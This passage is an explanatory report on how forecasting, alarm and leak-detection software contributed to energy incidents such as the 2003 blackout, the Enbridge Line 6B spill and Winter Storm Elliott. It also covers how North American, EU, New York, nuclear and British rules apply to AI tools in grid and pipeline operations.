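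MISO regarded both the state estimator and the simulation tool as still under development, which helps to explain the missing data links. Other tools still worked, but their warnings came late. AEP's simulations showed a possible overload at about 15:33, and a simpler MISO tool that watched selected parts of the grid prompted a call to FirstEnergy at 15:36. Two of FirstEnergy's major lines had already failed by then.

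An AI detector can fail in the same way as FirstEnergy's alarms if its data feed stops or its software freezes. Operators can treat a lack of alarms as a sign that nothing is wrong only if something regularly confirms that the detector is working, such as a test signal sent the whole way from a sensor to the screen.

Such a check would not catch drift, because a model that has lost accuracy still runs normally. MISO's state estimator was safer than many trained models in one respect, because when its inputs contradicted each other, the equations did not balance and the program automatically reported a large mismatch. A demand model that receives a wrong input will usually still return a plausible number, so an engineer has to add a separate input check to get such a warning.

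### Seventeen hours of explained alarms

Enbridge's Line 6B carried crude oil across Michigan to Ontario. It burst near Marshall, Michigan, at 17:58 on 25 July 2010, during the last minute of a planned shutdown. *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), the investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), puts the spill at 843,444 gallons, or about 3.2 million litres. Enbridge pumped 81 per cent of that into the broken pipe during two restarts the next morning.

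The leak-detection software used a physics model of the pipeline to calculate the expected flow at each point from pressures, temperatures, flows and the density of the oil. It compared the result with the flow meter readings and raised an alarm if the difference exceeded a threshold over 5 minutes, 20 minutes or 2 hours. A 5-minute alarm indicated the largest leaks.

The model was based on the assumption that the pipe was full of liquid, so Enbridge's procedures described it as unreliable when there was a gap in the liquid. Such a gap, which pipeline staff call column separation, forms when the pressure falls far enough for some of the oil to turn to vapour. But a rupture also drains the pipe and lowers the pressure, which produces the same signs. Staff were therefore discounting the alarm because of a condition that a large leak would create.

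A 5-minute alarm appeared within about five minutes of the rupture. The analyst who supported the software attributed it to column separation. The alarm soon cleared, which reassured staff, but these alarms always cleared after a shutdown because the oil stopped flowing.

At 04:04 the next shift restarted the line, and new alarms followed within eight minutes. A second analyst again gave column separation as the cause. Oil was entering the pipe at about 396,000 gallons an hour, but after nearly an hour the terminal at the far end had received only 71,062 gallons. Enbridge's procedure required staff to treat a difference of more than 10 per cent as a confirmed leak. The pipeline operator told a colleague that either the line had drained during the shutdown or it was leaking.

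A shift lead stopped the line at 05:03 and phoned the on-call supervisor. The analyst joined the call and said the alarm was false because the software was unreliable during column separation. The supervisor approved another attempt, which lasted from 07:20 to 07:52 and produced more alarms.

Later that morning a regional manager saw no need to send anyone to look, reasoning that "if it's a rupture someone's going to notice that". Residents had been calling the emergency number about a smell since 21:25 the previous evening, but nobody had told Enbridge. The manager agreed to a third restart. At 11:17, before it began, a gas utility worker phoned to report oil in a creek, and Enbridge began closing valves within a minute.

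### Why Enbridge's staff trusted the wrong explanation

The software detected the rupture but could not distinguish it from a harmless gap. During the first restart, it also used wrong pressures for one pumping station, because staff had closed valves there and the analyst had not yet updated the model. This gave people another reason to distrust it. However, the near-zero pressure at Marshall and the missing oil were evidence of a leak that did not depend on the software's output.

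Experience on other pipelines probably misled Enbridge's staff. In 2010 the company's analysts received an average of between 1.6 and 4.2 calls about leak alarms per shift, and one analyst estimated that column separation explained three out of five. On Line 6B, staff had attributed only three alarms to it in the previous year, none of them near Marshall. Column separation usually occurs where a pipeline crosses higher ground, and the land near Marshall is almost flat. The share of false alarms across the network was therefore a poor guide to this alarm, just as the transformer detector's precision on one fleet is a poor guide to its precision on a newer one.

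The NTSB placed much of the responsibility on the company. Enbridge trained its operators individually, so they had not practised handling a leak together with analysts and supervisors. It required operators to requalify, but not analysts, shift leads or supervisors. In practice, the analyst became the leader in the control room, and others accepted the analyst's explanation even though they had the authority and evidence to reject it.

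Enbridge also had a rule that should have limited the damage, which required operators to shut down a line if they could not explain abnormal readings within ten minutes. The company adopted it after a 1991 spill of 1.7 million gallons in Minnesota, in which staff had also blamed column separation. Staff had since become used to exceeding the limit, and during the first restart a shift lead relied on an unapproved draft procedure that allowed more time. The two restarts added 683,436 gallons to the spill, an average of about 75,000 gallons for every ten minutes of pumping.

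Enbridge staff might have believed the detection software if it had produced fewer false alarms or taken account of the flat terrain. But an AI assistant in the analyst's role could have made things worse by offering a fluent, familiar explanation for each new alarm. Operators need to check the explanation separately from the alarm, because the explanation can be wrong even when the alarm is right.

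Enbridge's written rule is harder to apply to trained models. Its engineers knew that the physics model failed when there was vapour in the pipe, so they could name that condition in a procedure. The conditions in which a trained model fails are often unknown until someone finds them by testing, so a company may not be able to write an equally precise warning.

### The crack that missed the repair list

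The NTSB also traced the rupture to a maintenance decision five years earlier. In 2005 an inspection device travelling through the pipe detected six crack-like defects on the section that later burst. The longest measured 51.6 inches (1.3 metres) and grew into the rupture. Enbridge's engineers calculated the pressure at which each defect would make the pipe fail. They scheduled excavations for defects with a failure pressure below a threshold, but did not schedule any for these six.

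Enbridge's threshold for digging up a crack on this section was a predicted failure pressure below 796 pounds per square inch (psi), the pressure the pipe had withstood in a test. For corrosion, the threshold was 867 psi. The longest crack's predicted failure pressure was between the two, so Enbridge would have dug it up if it had applied the same safety margin to cracks as to corrosion. A larger margin for cracks would have made more sense, because Enbridge considered the crack measurements less reliable.

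Several choices in the calculation made the pipe look stronger than it was:

- Enbridge treated the measured crack depth as exact, although the device could be wrong by 0.02 inches in either direction.
- It used a wall thickness of 0.285 inches from the crack inspection, 14 per cent more than the nominal 0.25 inches.
- It did not allow for corrosion next to the crack. The device measured depth from the corroded surface and so underestimated how far the crack had penetrated the original wall.

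The NTSB repeated the calculation with different assumptions and found that correcting any one of them would have put the crack on the excavation list. Enbridge's estimate of crack growth considered only metal fatigue, but cracks can grow at least ten times as fast when corrosion contributes. The highest pressure recorded just downstream of the pumping station before the rupture was 486 psi, far below either threshold.

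The classification of the defects also mattered. A junior analyst at the inspection contractor had classified them as clusters of small cracks, but a supervisor changed this to single cracks. Enbridge excavated clusters if their longest crack exceeded 2.5 inches. When the contractor reanalyzed the data after the accident, it measured a 3.5-inch crack.

In 2007 another Enbridge pipeline ruptured at a crack that the company had assessed as safe. Enbridge then began to allow for measurement error on that line, but never applied the new method to the 2005 data from Line 6B. A machine learning failure score also depends on uncertain measurements, labels and a chosen threshold, so equipment that narrowly scored as safe needs to be rescored whenever the method improves.

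### Demand forecasts in Winter Storm Elliott

Winter Storm Elliott brought a sudden, severe cold spell to much of North America just before Christmas 2022. PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023) explains how the grid operator produced its demand forecasts:

1. PJM combined forecasts from three weather companies, giving more weight to those that had recently been more accurate.
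2. Several models, trained on three years of past data, each turned the weather into a demand forecast. PJM's account of the process does not name the type of model.
3. The software combined the models' forecasts into one and updated it every hour.
4. For the next-day forecast, staff adjusted the result for the models' known weaknesses, with extra attention to holidays, and agreed the final figure with the control room.

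On 22 December the forecast peak for the next day was 124,600 MW. Staff raised it to 127,000 MW, but the actual peak was 136,010 MW. Their adjustment removed about a fifth of the error, but the forecast was still 9,010 MW, or 6.6 per cent, too low. S&P Global (2023) quoted PJM's figure for the peak as roughly 140,500 MW, which would make the error larger.

Other grid operators had similar trouble. The table combines PJM's own figures with those that S&P Global reported for two other operators.

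| Grid operator | Date | Forecast peak | Actual peak | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PJM | 23 December | 127,000 MW | 136,010 MW | 6.6% |
| MISO | 23 December | 100,033 MW | 105,916 MW | 5.6% |
| ERCOT | 22 December | 67,775 MW | 73,658 MW | 8.0% |

PJM and MISO attributed their forecast errors mainly to a lack of comparable days in their models' training data. In parts of PJM's area, the temperature fell by 29°F (16°C) in 12 hours, breaking the record of 22°F set in 2014, and the cold coincided with a holiday weekend. MISO found no December day in its historical data with temperatures close to those expected. PJM's three-year training period also excluded the 2014 cold spell. A longer period would have included it, but would also have trained the models on older patterns of electricity use. PJM considered whether more homes had switched to electric heating and found no sign of a shift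 large enough to explain the error.

Staff had improved an earlier forecast by adjusting it, but they made a further misjudgement on the morning of 23 December. Demand was running below the forecast, and they concluded that the holiday was reducing it and would do so again the next day. Demand then climbed all day as the cold moved in. The morning figures were probably low at least partly because the cold had not yet arrived everywhere. Slides by the consultant Sotkiewicz show that the forecast made at 05:45 on 23 December for 08:00 the next day was 119,745 MW, 8.62 per cent too low.

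PJM's monthly error figure shows little of the effect of a large error on a single day. PJM's operations report for December 2022 (Schwarz, 2023) gave an average peak error of 2.20 per cent. A miss of 6.6 per cent on one day adds only 0.2 percentage points to the average for a 31-day month. Alison Silverstein, a consultant who had worked for federal and Texas regulators, told S&P Global that "what matters is not the mean but the misses".

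### How much the forecast error mattered

PJM began 23 December with about 158,000 MW of capacity, 31,000 MW more than the forecast peak. If the power stations had run as their owners promised, PJM would still have had about 22,000 MW to spare at the actual peak, before exports.

Power station failures were the larger problem. From about 14:00 on 23 December, PJM was losing around 1,800 MW an hour as generators broke down or did not start. By the morning peak on 24 December, it was missing approximately 57,000 MW, according to PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott FAQ* (2023), about five times the error in the early demand forecast for that hour. PJM had little or no notice of 92 per cent of the failures. Owners had reported the stations as available, so even with a perfect demand model, the operators would have badly misjudged supply.

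PJM's operators called on fast reserve five times in two days. On 23 December they began to cut exports shortly after 16:00 and asked neighbouring grids in the north-east for 1,500 MW of shared reserve. At 17:30 they ordered power stations to exceed their normal maximum output and activated contracts under which customers reduce their use. They did not have to cut off any customers that day or the next.

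PJM had not started slow power stations in advance because it expected a surplus. By the evening peak on 23 December, it was too late to use about 3,000 MW of them. An accurate demand forecast might not have changed that decision, because PJM would still have expected a surplus of about 22,000 MW. The damage came from the demand and supply errors combined, which would not be apparent from testing the demand model alone.

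PJM had also underestimated the danger in its planning. In its capacity studies, it assumed that shortages were most likely when demand peaked, usually in summer. It expected cold weather to cut regional gas production by 2 to 3 billion cubic feet a day, but the loss was closer to 10 billion. PJM recommended that owners test power stations that had not run recently, but did not require it. Of the units that had not run in the four weeks before the storm, 70.5 per cent had an outage. Rarely used units may be older or less reliable anyway, so test runs might not have prevented all of these failures. Even so, the date a unit last ran could have been a simple warning sign.

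### A software update before the storm

On 6 December, about two weeks before the storm, the Texas operator, ERCOT, began using an upgraded version of its main forecasting software. ERCOT told S&P Global that the upgraded system counted the effect of holidays twice, which made its demand forecasts too low. Staff noticed the error in the days before the storm.

Itron, the software's supplier, denied that the software was at fault. It said ERCOT had not had time to test the improvements thoroughly and chose to rely on other forecasts during the storm. ERCOT's backup system could use weather data from only one provider. An ERCOT forecaster later said that the backup system's errors were higher than Itron's models would have produced.

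ERCOT's staff noticed implausible output and stopped relying on it, as supervisors of such a tool should, but they then had to use a weaker fallback just as the weather became extreme. Running the upgrade alongside the old version over an earlier holiday, such as Thanksgiving, might have revealed the double counting before the upgrade replaced it. ERCOT later planned to buy an additional outside forecast as a backup.

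### Forecasts and trading in Germany in June 2019

On three days in June 2019, the German grid was so short of electricity that its operators had to make full use of their balancing energy for long periods and get help from other European countries. *German power grid strained at several moments in June, cause unclear*, an early report from Clean Energy Wire, cites market experts who suspected badly designed rules for balancing energy and thought renewable power was probably not to blame.

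German electricity companies manage accounts called balancing groups, in which they must match the power they supply or buy with the power they sell or use. The energy regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2020), judged the imbalances it investigated too severe to result from the usual causes, such as power station failures or fluctuating wind and solar output, and found large deviations in some companies' balancing groups. In a decision on several of these companies, the Bundesnetzagentur (2020) objected that their generation forecasts included energy that was not available to them.

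A separate investigation examined whether companies had exploited the situation through trading. Bundesnetzagentur's *Market manipulation in the wholesale energy market* (2020) distinguishes these cases from those concerning the duty to balance. The regulator examined more than 100 million pieces of data and found 21 suspicious trading situations, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Grid agency initiates fine proceedings after 2019 power grid strains* (2020).

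Bundesnetzagentur's *Fines for manipulation of wholesale energy market* (2021) explains why companies offered electricity shortly before delivery that they did not have and did not intend to supply. The exchange price was unusually high, so they could expect to earn more from the sale than they would pay for the balancing energy that replaced the missing power.

According to these decisions, the cause was what companies entered and sold, not a forecasting model that misjudged demand or the weather. But in the data, power that a company never had looks just like a forecast that was too high. A model retrained on those three days would learn to predict the companies' behaviour under one set of prices. That behaviour would change if the rules or prices changed, as in the feedback model.

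### Why an AI-related incident might not be recorded

None of these investigations attributes its event to a modern AI tool, and the two earliest cases date from before such tools were common in control rooms. The investigations cannot show how often AI contributes to energy disturbances now. Even a complete list of official accident reports would probably undercount the disturbances to which AI contributed.

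Investigators usually begin with a visible outcome, such as a blackout or a spill. If reserve covers a bad forecast, customers notice nothing and there may be no investigation. In its monthly statistics, PJM listed its 6 per cent underestimate on 10 June 2026 as a forecast error caused by early heat and storms. That description is accurate, but it does not show whether a different model would have done better with the same weather forecast.

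The way companies classify incidents can also hide a model's role in them. NERC's 521 voluntary reports concerned companies that had lost parts of their energy management systems. A model that runs normally but gives a wrong answer does not fit that description. In Texas, the operator and the supplier could not agree on whether the holiday error was a software problem.

Missing alerts are even harder to find. If a transformer fails after a model gave it a low risk score, investigators will examine the transformer and perhaps its oil samples, but they may never learn that the score kept it off the inspection list. The NTSB found an equivalent decision at Enbridge only because the 2005 inspection data and the excavation criteria still existed and its engineers could repeat the calculation.

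Surviving records do not always explain a failure, even with conventional software. Investigators of the 2003 blackout had phone recordings and server logs, yet they could not establish why some of FirstEnergy's remote terminals failed and others did not. They also could not tell whether an operator wrote the 14:14 log entry about the loss of alarms at that time or added it later. With an AI tool, investigators would need a record of what the operator saw as well as the ability to reproduce the tool's output.

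Finding a faulty AI output in the records would not prove that it contributed to an accident. Investigators of the 2003 blackout had the same problem with equipment, so they simulated the afternoon again with individual lines and generators kept in service. The simulations showed that losing the generating unit had mattered and that losing the line in southern Ohio had not, apart from its effect on the state estimator. Investigators could test an AI tool similarly by replacing its output with a correct one and working out which decisions would have changed. To assess how operators would have acted, they would have to rely on interviews, procedures and perhaps simulator trials, because nobody can rerun an operator's judgement exactly.

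## What law and regulators require

In December 2026, few of the binding rules for energy companies mentioned AI. Most duties affecting a forecast or an anomaly detector applied to any control-room software, and most of what regulators had written specifically about AI was advice.

| Rule or guidance | Binding in December 2026? | Specific to AI? |
|---|---|---|
| North American reliability standards, including TOP-010 | Yes | No |
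| US pipeline control-room rules | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Not until 2 December 2027 | Yes |
| New York's order to report AI uses | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear safety rules | Yes | No |
| Nuclear regulators' joint paper on AI | No | Yes |
| Ofgem's AI guidance in Great Britain | No | Yes |
| Security agencies' joint guidance on AI in operational technology | No | Yes |

### Alarm failures and bad data on the North American grid

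NERC's reliability standards are mandatory in the United States once FERC has approved them, and several Canadian provinces adopt them too. One of them, TOP-010, deals with the kind of silent alarm failure that preceded the 2003 blackout. Its text, NERC's *Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities*, applies to transmission operators, which run high-voltage lines, and to balancing authorities, which match supply and demand in their areas. It has four requirements:

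1. A transmission operator must have a procedure for judging the quality of its real-time data, showing that quality to the person on shift, and dealing with whoever supplies faulty data that affects its assessment of the grid.
2. A balancing authority must have the same kind of procedure for the data it uses in its own analysis.
3. A transmission operator must also have a procedure for judging the quality of the analysis itself, such as the state estimator's result.
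4. Both must have a monitor that notifies operators when the alarm software fails.

NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) gives examples of suspect data: a value outside its permitted range, a reading that has not updated in time, or a manually entered number that replaced the measured one. To judge an analysis, a company can check whether the calculation reached a solution and how far the result differs from the measurements. The alarm monitor can be a "heartbeat" program, which typically checks for a regular signal from the alarm software and alerts staff if the signal stops.

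The drafters removed the word "independent" from the fourth requirement, so the monitor can be part of the same control system. However, it must not fail when the alarm software does. The monitor must also notify the operators, whereas FirstEnergy's servers had alerted only IT staff. NERC's related standard *IRO-018-1(i)* puts the same duty on reliability coordinators such as MISO.

These requirements apply however the software works, so TOP-010 also covers AI that does one of these jobs. If a transmission company used a neural network to estimate which line failures would overload other equipment, the third requirement would oblige it to set quality criteria for the estimates. The company could run the full physics calculation on a sample of cases and warn its operators when the network's estimates differed from the calculated results by more than a set amount. Checking only whether the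 network had reached a solution would not be enough, because a trained network nearly always returns an answer.

### What TOP-010 leaves uncovered

The third requirement does not apply to balancing authorities. TOP-010 requires them to check the data going into their analysis, but not the quality of the result. A demand model that has drifted can therefore produce a poor forecast for the next hour from perfect data without any breach of the standard.

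TOP-010 also covers only real-time work, not the day-ahead demand forecast. Another standard, TOP-002, requires balancing authorities to have a next-day plan that addresses expected demand and reserve, but it sets no limit on forecast error. TOP-010 applies to owners of power stations and transformers only if they also act as transmission operators or balancing authorities, so it does not cover most turbine detectors and maintenance rankings.

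Even where the standard applies, it does not set a minimum accuracy or a maximum false alarm rate. Each company writes its own criteria. A check for missing or out-of-range data will catch a thermometer that reads 200°C, but probably not one that reads 5°C too low.

The rules on keeping evidence are also weak when applied to trained models. A transmission operator must keep evidence about the quality of its analysis for only 30 days, unless an enforcement authority asks for longer. For the other three requirements, companies must keep evidence for the current and previous calendar years, except operator logs and voice recordings, which they must keep for at least 90 days. An engineer who noticed in June that a model had been getting worse since January might find that the early evidence was gone.

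NERC's standards do not cover oil and gas pipelines, but US pipeline safety regulations require operators to review their control-room safety alarms and check each month for monitored points that produced false alarms or had their alarms switched off. Oil pipeline operators that use leak-detection software must also follow an industry standard on testing it and training staff. These rules would apply equally to a trained model and to the physics model Enbridge used, but they do not specify what share of leaks the software must detect.

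### How the EU decides whether a tool is high-risk

The EU's AI Act has rules for AI in particular, and its main duties for energy companies apply to "high-risk" systems. A company can classify a tool under the Act's 2024 text in three steps:

1. Decide whether the tool is an AI system. The Act covers software that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. It does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people.
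2. Decide whether the supplier intends the tool to be a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component either performs a safety function or would endanger people or property if it failed.
3. Check for an exception. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a person's assessment. The supplier must document its reasons for using the exception.

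The second step is the hardest. The definition is broad, since many failures on a grid could eventually endanger someone. But an explanatory passage in the Act describes safety components of infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people's safety but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. Its examples include systems that monitor water pressure or control fire alarms in data centres. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* lists clarifications of scope among the 2026 amendments, so a company should classify its tools under the amended text.

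### A forecaster, a maintenance ranker and a shutdown detector

Software that forecasts electricity demand a day ahead is probably not high-risk. An operator cannot schedule power stations without a forecast, and the forecast does not directly protect equipment or people. Someone could still argue that the software is high-risk under the broader definition, because a large underestimate on a freezing evening may contribute to power cuts that endanger people. That argument would be much stronger if the software automatically cut off customers whenever it predicted a shortage.

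A maintenance ranker is harder to classify. If it lists transformers for an engineer who examines each one, the exception for preparing an assessment may apply. If a gas company stops its scheduled inspections and inspects only the pipes the model ranks highly, no person will have assessed the other pipes, and a missed defect in one of them could cause an explosion. The same model could therefore be low-risk for one intended use and high-risk for another.

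A trained detector that automatically shuts down a turbine or closes a gas valve to prevent damage is the clearest high-risk case. Requiring a person to approve the shutdown would not necessarily change that classification, because a system can perform a safety function even when people decide how to respond, as a fire alarm does. A conventional relay that does the same job by tripping at a fixed speed would fall outside the Act, because engineers wrote its rule.

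The list of energy supplies also omits oil. A trained leak detector on a crude-oil pipeline like Enbridge's Line 6B would not be high-risk under this entry, although the same detector on a gas pipeline might be. The oil-pipeline detector could still come under the Act through EU product-safety law.

### Duties on accuracy and human oversight

The EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout its life, and its supplier must state that level and the metrics used. The Act does not specify a level or a metric, so buyers will still have to ask suppliers for the system's precision on equipment like their own.

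The system must also withstand errors and faults. The Act suggests backups and fail-safe plans for this. If a model keeps learning after installation, the supplier must reduce the risk that biased outputs will distort its later inputs. That duty could apply to some feedback between forecasts and demand, but only if the forecasting system is classed as high-risk.

The duties on human oversight are more detailed. The supplier must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice abnormal behaviour, disregard or override its output, and stop it. The company using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, monitor the system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months, compared with the 30 days that TOP-010 requires for evidence about analysis.

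The Act also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. Telling them about it will probably not be enough, because in Bahner, Hüper and Manzey's experiment, warning people that the aid could make mistakes worked less well than having them practice with an aid that made some.

Letting people override the shutdown detector can be dangerous, as Enbridge's two restarts showed. The Act requires oversight to suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the circumstances, so a supplier could reasonably let the detector act immediately and have people review the shutdown before a restart.

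Suppliers must also report serious incidents, within two days if the incident is a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. These reports could reveal failures that now go unrecorded, but a blackout that ends within hours may not count as irreversible, and a bad forecast that reserves cover certainly would not.

### When the EU duties begin

High-risk duties for these tools were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament voted 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, for amendments that postponed these duties so that the necessary standards and support would be ready (*Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading*, 2026). According to Cooley, the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026.

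Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new compliance date for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes energy supply. AI that is a safety component of a product already covered by certain EU product-safety laws has until August 2028. European utilities do not yet have to meet the Act's accuracy and oversight requirements for these tools, but they must still follow the EU's technology-neutral rules on grid operation.

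A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Public authorities must still comply, but they have a longer deadline. A company could therefore still be using an exempt detector years after 2027. If it retrains the detector every month, it will have to decide when the accumulated changes amount to a significant design change.

### New York's inventory of AI uses

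As a first step, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities on 17 September 2026 to submit an inventory of every AI use in their operations within 60 days, along with their policies and procedures. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that the commission will compare those procedures with commonly accepted AI governance frameworks.

The commission warned that problems such as invented answers, bias, configuration errors, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness" could affect the safety and reliability of critical infrastructure. "Functional brittleness" presumably means that a tool works well until conditions change. The commission's chairman, Rory Christian, said that some of the utilities' AI work had already benefited New Yorkers, but that "any new tools come with risks".

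The order defines an AI system as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. Read literally, this could include a simple regression forecast, or a search tool like GridOptions that has no trained model. Such a broad definition adds little work when the duty is to describe a tool, but in a law with heavy testing duties it would burden a lot of ordinary software.

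According to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026), utilities will have to report twice a year and state whether each tool uses conventional machine learning or generative AI. Repeated reports should help with abandoned projects, because readers can ask why a tool listed in one inventory is missing from the next.

Neither report mentions a duty to disclose error rates, false alarms or how often staff override a tool. The order is addressed to utilities, but the federal government regulates the organisation that runs New York's grid and schedules its power stations. So the inventories may omit the demand forecasts that matter most for the state's reserve.

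Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, told Utility Dive that it uses AI to find potential equipment problems before they affect customers or public safety. National Grid said it would provide the inventory. The 60 days ended on 16 November, but news outlets do not appear to have covered the filings by early December.

### Nuclear regulators ask for more evidence as the stakes rise

Nuclear regulators already have a way to scale the evidence they demand to the possible consequences of a failure. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) divides safety equipment into three classes by importance. Its guidance gives an indicative range for how often equipment in each class may fail when needed. The second column below shows the least demanding end of each range.

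The third column shows how hard it is to demonstrate that reliability by testing alone. A system that fails with probability p each time has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of working n times in a row. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below p, an engineer needs enough consecutive successes to bring this chance below 5 per cent.

| ONR safety class | Chance of failing when needed must be below | Consecutive successes needed |
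|---|---|---|
| 3 (least important) | 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 (most important) | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |

Even a model that caught all 18 faults in Liu and colleagues' turbine test would fall short of the first row. The calculation also assumes that the test cases are independent and resemble those the system will meet in use, which is difficult to establish for a model trained on a few rare failures. For software important to safety, ONR expects, in addition to test counts, evidence that the developers followed a sound process and checks of the finished product by people independent of them.

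In 2024 ONR and the US and Canadian nuclear regulators published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It advises developers to consider how serious a failure would be and how much the AI does without a person. The US regulator, the NRC, had already set out a scale of autonomy in its 2023 strategic plan for AI, from tools that inform a person to machines that act without human intervention. Both documents are advisory, but the underlying safety rules are binding.

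Under this approach, a tool like VIPER, which advises staff on equipment that is not safety-related, needs relatively little evidence. A trained model that could prevent a reactor from shutting down would need far more, and might never get approval. The EU's approach is less gradual. Once a tool counts as high-risk, all the high-risk duties apply, although what is "appropriate" can vary, and none of them apply to a tool just below the threshold.

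Energy companies outside the nuclear industry could apply the principle without the full cost. A transformer ranking used to add inspections might need only a backtest and a few months of shadow running, while one used to replace inspections would need evidence about the failures it misses.

### Ofgem's guidance in Great Britain

Ofgem, which regulates Great Britain's gas and electricity markets, published *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* in 2025. The guidance is voluntary, but companies must still meet their licence conditions and the laws on safety, data protection and consumer protection. Ofgem asks them to use AI in ways that are safe, secure, fair and environmentally sustainable.

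The guidance covers governance, risk and competence. Under it, a company should make senior people accountable for its use of AI, assess the risks of each use in proportion to the possible harm, and make sure staff have the skills to supervise it. Because the guidance applies to everything from customer service to grid operation, it does not set specific limits such as an acceptable miss rate for a leak detector.

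Ofgem considered the existing rules adequate for how energy companies were using AI. A British utility that ignores the guidance does not break a rule by doing so, but after a failure it may find it harder to show that it had taken reasonable care.

### Are technology-neutral rules enough?

*Integrating AI into Compliance Programs*, by Schlottmann of the power-industry contractor NAES, takes a view similar to Ofgem's. It argues that AI does not change a company's basic obligations under the North American standards, and that companies should review AI like any other tool that affects reliability. The reviewer should ask whether the company controls the tool, can trace what it did and can check its output.

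Accident records lend considerable support to technology-neutral rules. Conventional software was involved in both the 2003 blackout and the Enbridge spill, so a rule limited to AI would have applied to neither. Neutral rules also avoid disputes about whether a regression model is AI, and they still apply when a supplier replaces one kind of model with another.

*AI Change Management for Utilities*, by the security consultancy Ampyx Cyber, identifies a gap in NERC's security standard CIP-010. The standard requires companies to record a baseline for important control systems, including their software versions and security patches, and to control changes to it. Ampyx Cyber points out that a supplier can update a model and change the tool's behaviour without changing this baseline, so the utility's change process may never detect the update. For example, a supplier might retrain a model that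 runs on the supplier's servers, which would change the utility's alerts while the software on the utility's computers stayed the same.

Schlottmann recommends that companies keep validation records, version histories and change records for AI tools, which would help to catch such an update. Schlottmann describes these as recommended practice, not as a separate AI standard. A company that followed the advice would be much better protected than one that only met the minimum, which suggests that the existing rules work best for companies that exceed them. NAES and Ampyx Cyber both sell compliance services, so neither is disinterested.

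NERC has reviewed its security standards against new risks, including AI. *CIP Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026) reports a survey with 88 responses in which attacks on AI tools ranked 18th of 21 risks. The ranking is weak evidence because the scores were close together and 43 responses showed signs that the number of risks had tired the respondents. It also concerned deliberate attacks, not models that become inaccurate on their own. NERC recommended changes to the standards on matters such as login security, encryption and cloud services, but none specific to AI.

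Soo Jin Kim, a NERC vice president, told the American Public Power Association that the operating environment was "evolving faster than the scope and cadence of standards development". Regulators can move faster when the threat is physical and visible. In July 2026 FERC ordered mandatory standards for data centres and other large computing loads (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*), and NERC submitted a proposal in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). Those rules treat data centres as customers whose power use could disturb the grid, and do not cover AI that helps to run the grid.

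More AI-specific law also has drawbacks. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the recent amendments only postponed the problem. This criticism is about the Act in general, not energy. A utility might respond to demanding requirements by keeping an older detector that misses more faults, or by describing a new one as merely advisory.

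NERC could close the gaps in the North American standards without defining AI. Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) reports that NERC is considering security standards that set objectives instead of relying on hardware-based models from two decades ago. One such objective could require operators to know when the behaviour of software they rely on has changed, whoever changed it and wherever it runs. NERC could also extend TOP-010's third requirement to the forecasts that balancing authorities use. Balancing authorities would then have to set their own limits for forecast error, show operators when a model exceeded them and have a procedure for responding.

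## How a tool is tested, supervised and withdrawn

Existing rules leave energy companies to work out how to test most AI tools. Much of the public advice comes from two documents. CISA and eight other security agencies issued joint guidance on operational technology in December 2025. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025) gives electric utilities ten recommendations. Both are voluntary and based on engineering judgement, and neither compares companies that followed such advice with companies that did not.

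The table shows one workable arrangement, from start to finish, for the agencies' fictional company, which wants 30 days' warning of failures in an industrial generator. The stages draw on both documents, but neither specifies who can stop a tool at each stage, so the last column is only a suggestion.

| Stage | Evidence needed to continue | Who may stop the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A written purpose, limits of use, and a reason to prefer AI to something simpler | Maintenance manager |
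| Tests on past data | Results on generators and years that played no part in training | An engineer outside the development team |
| Simulator trials | Staff reject most planted wrong alerts and still act on correct ones | The trainer |
| Shadow running | False alarms within a limit fixed in advance | The same independent engineer |
| Limited use | Inspections that find damage; a successful trial of the fallback | Anyone on duty |
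| Full use | Continued results within the limits | Anyone on duty |
| Any later change | A repeat of every test that the change could affect | Whoever controls software changes |

### The proposal

CISA advises companies to check first whether an established tool would do the job. For the generator, that might be a fixed vibration limit or an extra inspection each year. One of the agencies, NSA (2025), is stricter in its press release and advises adopting AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks.

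The proposal should also state what the tool is not for. The generator company might decide that an alert can bring an inspection forward but a low score can never postpone one. It might limit the tool to generators of one type, running at 40 to 100 per cent of full load, with at least a year of sensor data. Engineers can later turn these limits into automatic checks.

Stewart and colleagues ranked grid uses of AI by the harm that could result if someone manipulated the data or the model, with predictive maintenance lowest and autonomous grid control highest. They also rated the harm of doing without AI as low for predictive maintenance and high for fault detection. On these ratings, the generator company loses little by waiting for good evidence. The researchers based the ratings on their own judgement and warn that the severity depends on how a company uses the tool. Predictive maintenance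 on a generator that supplies an isolated town, for example, would deserve a higher rating.

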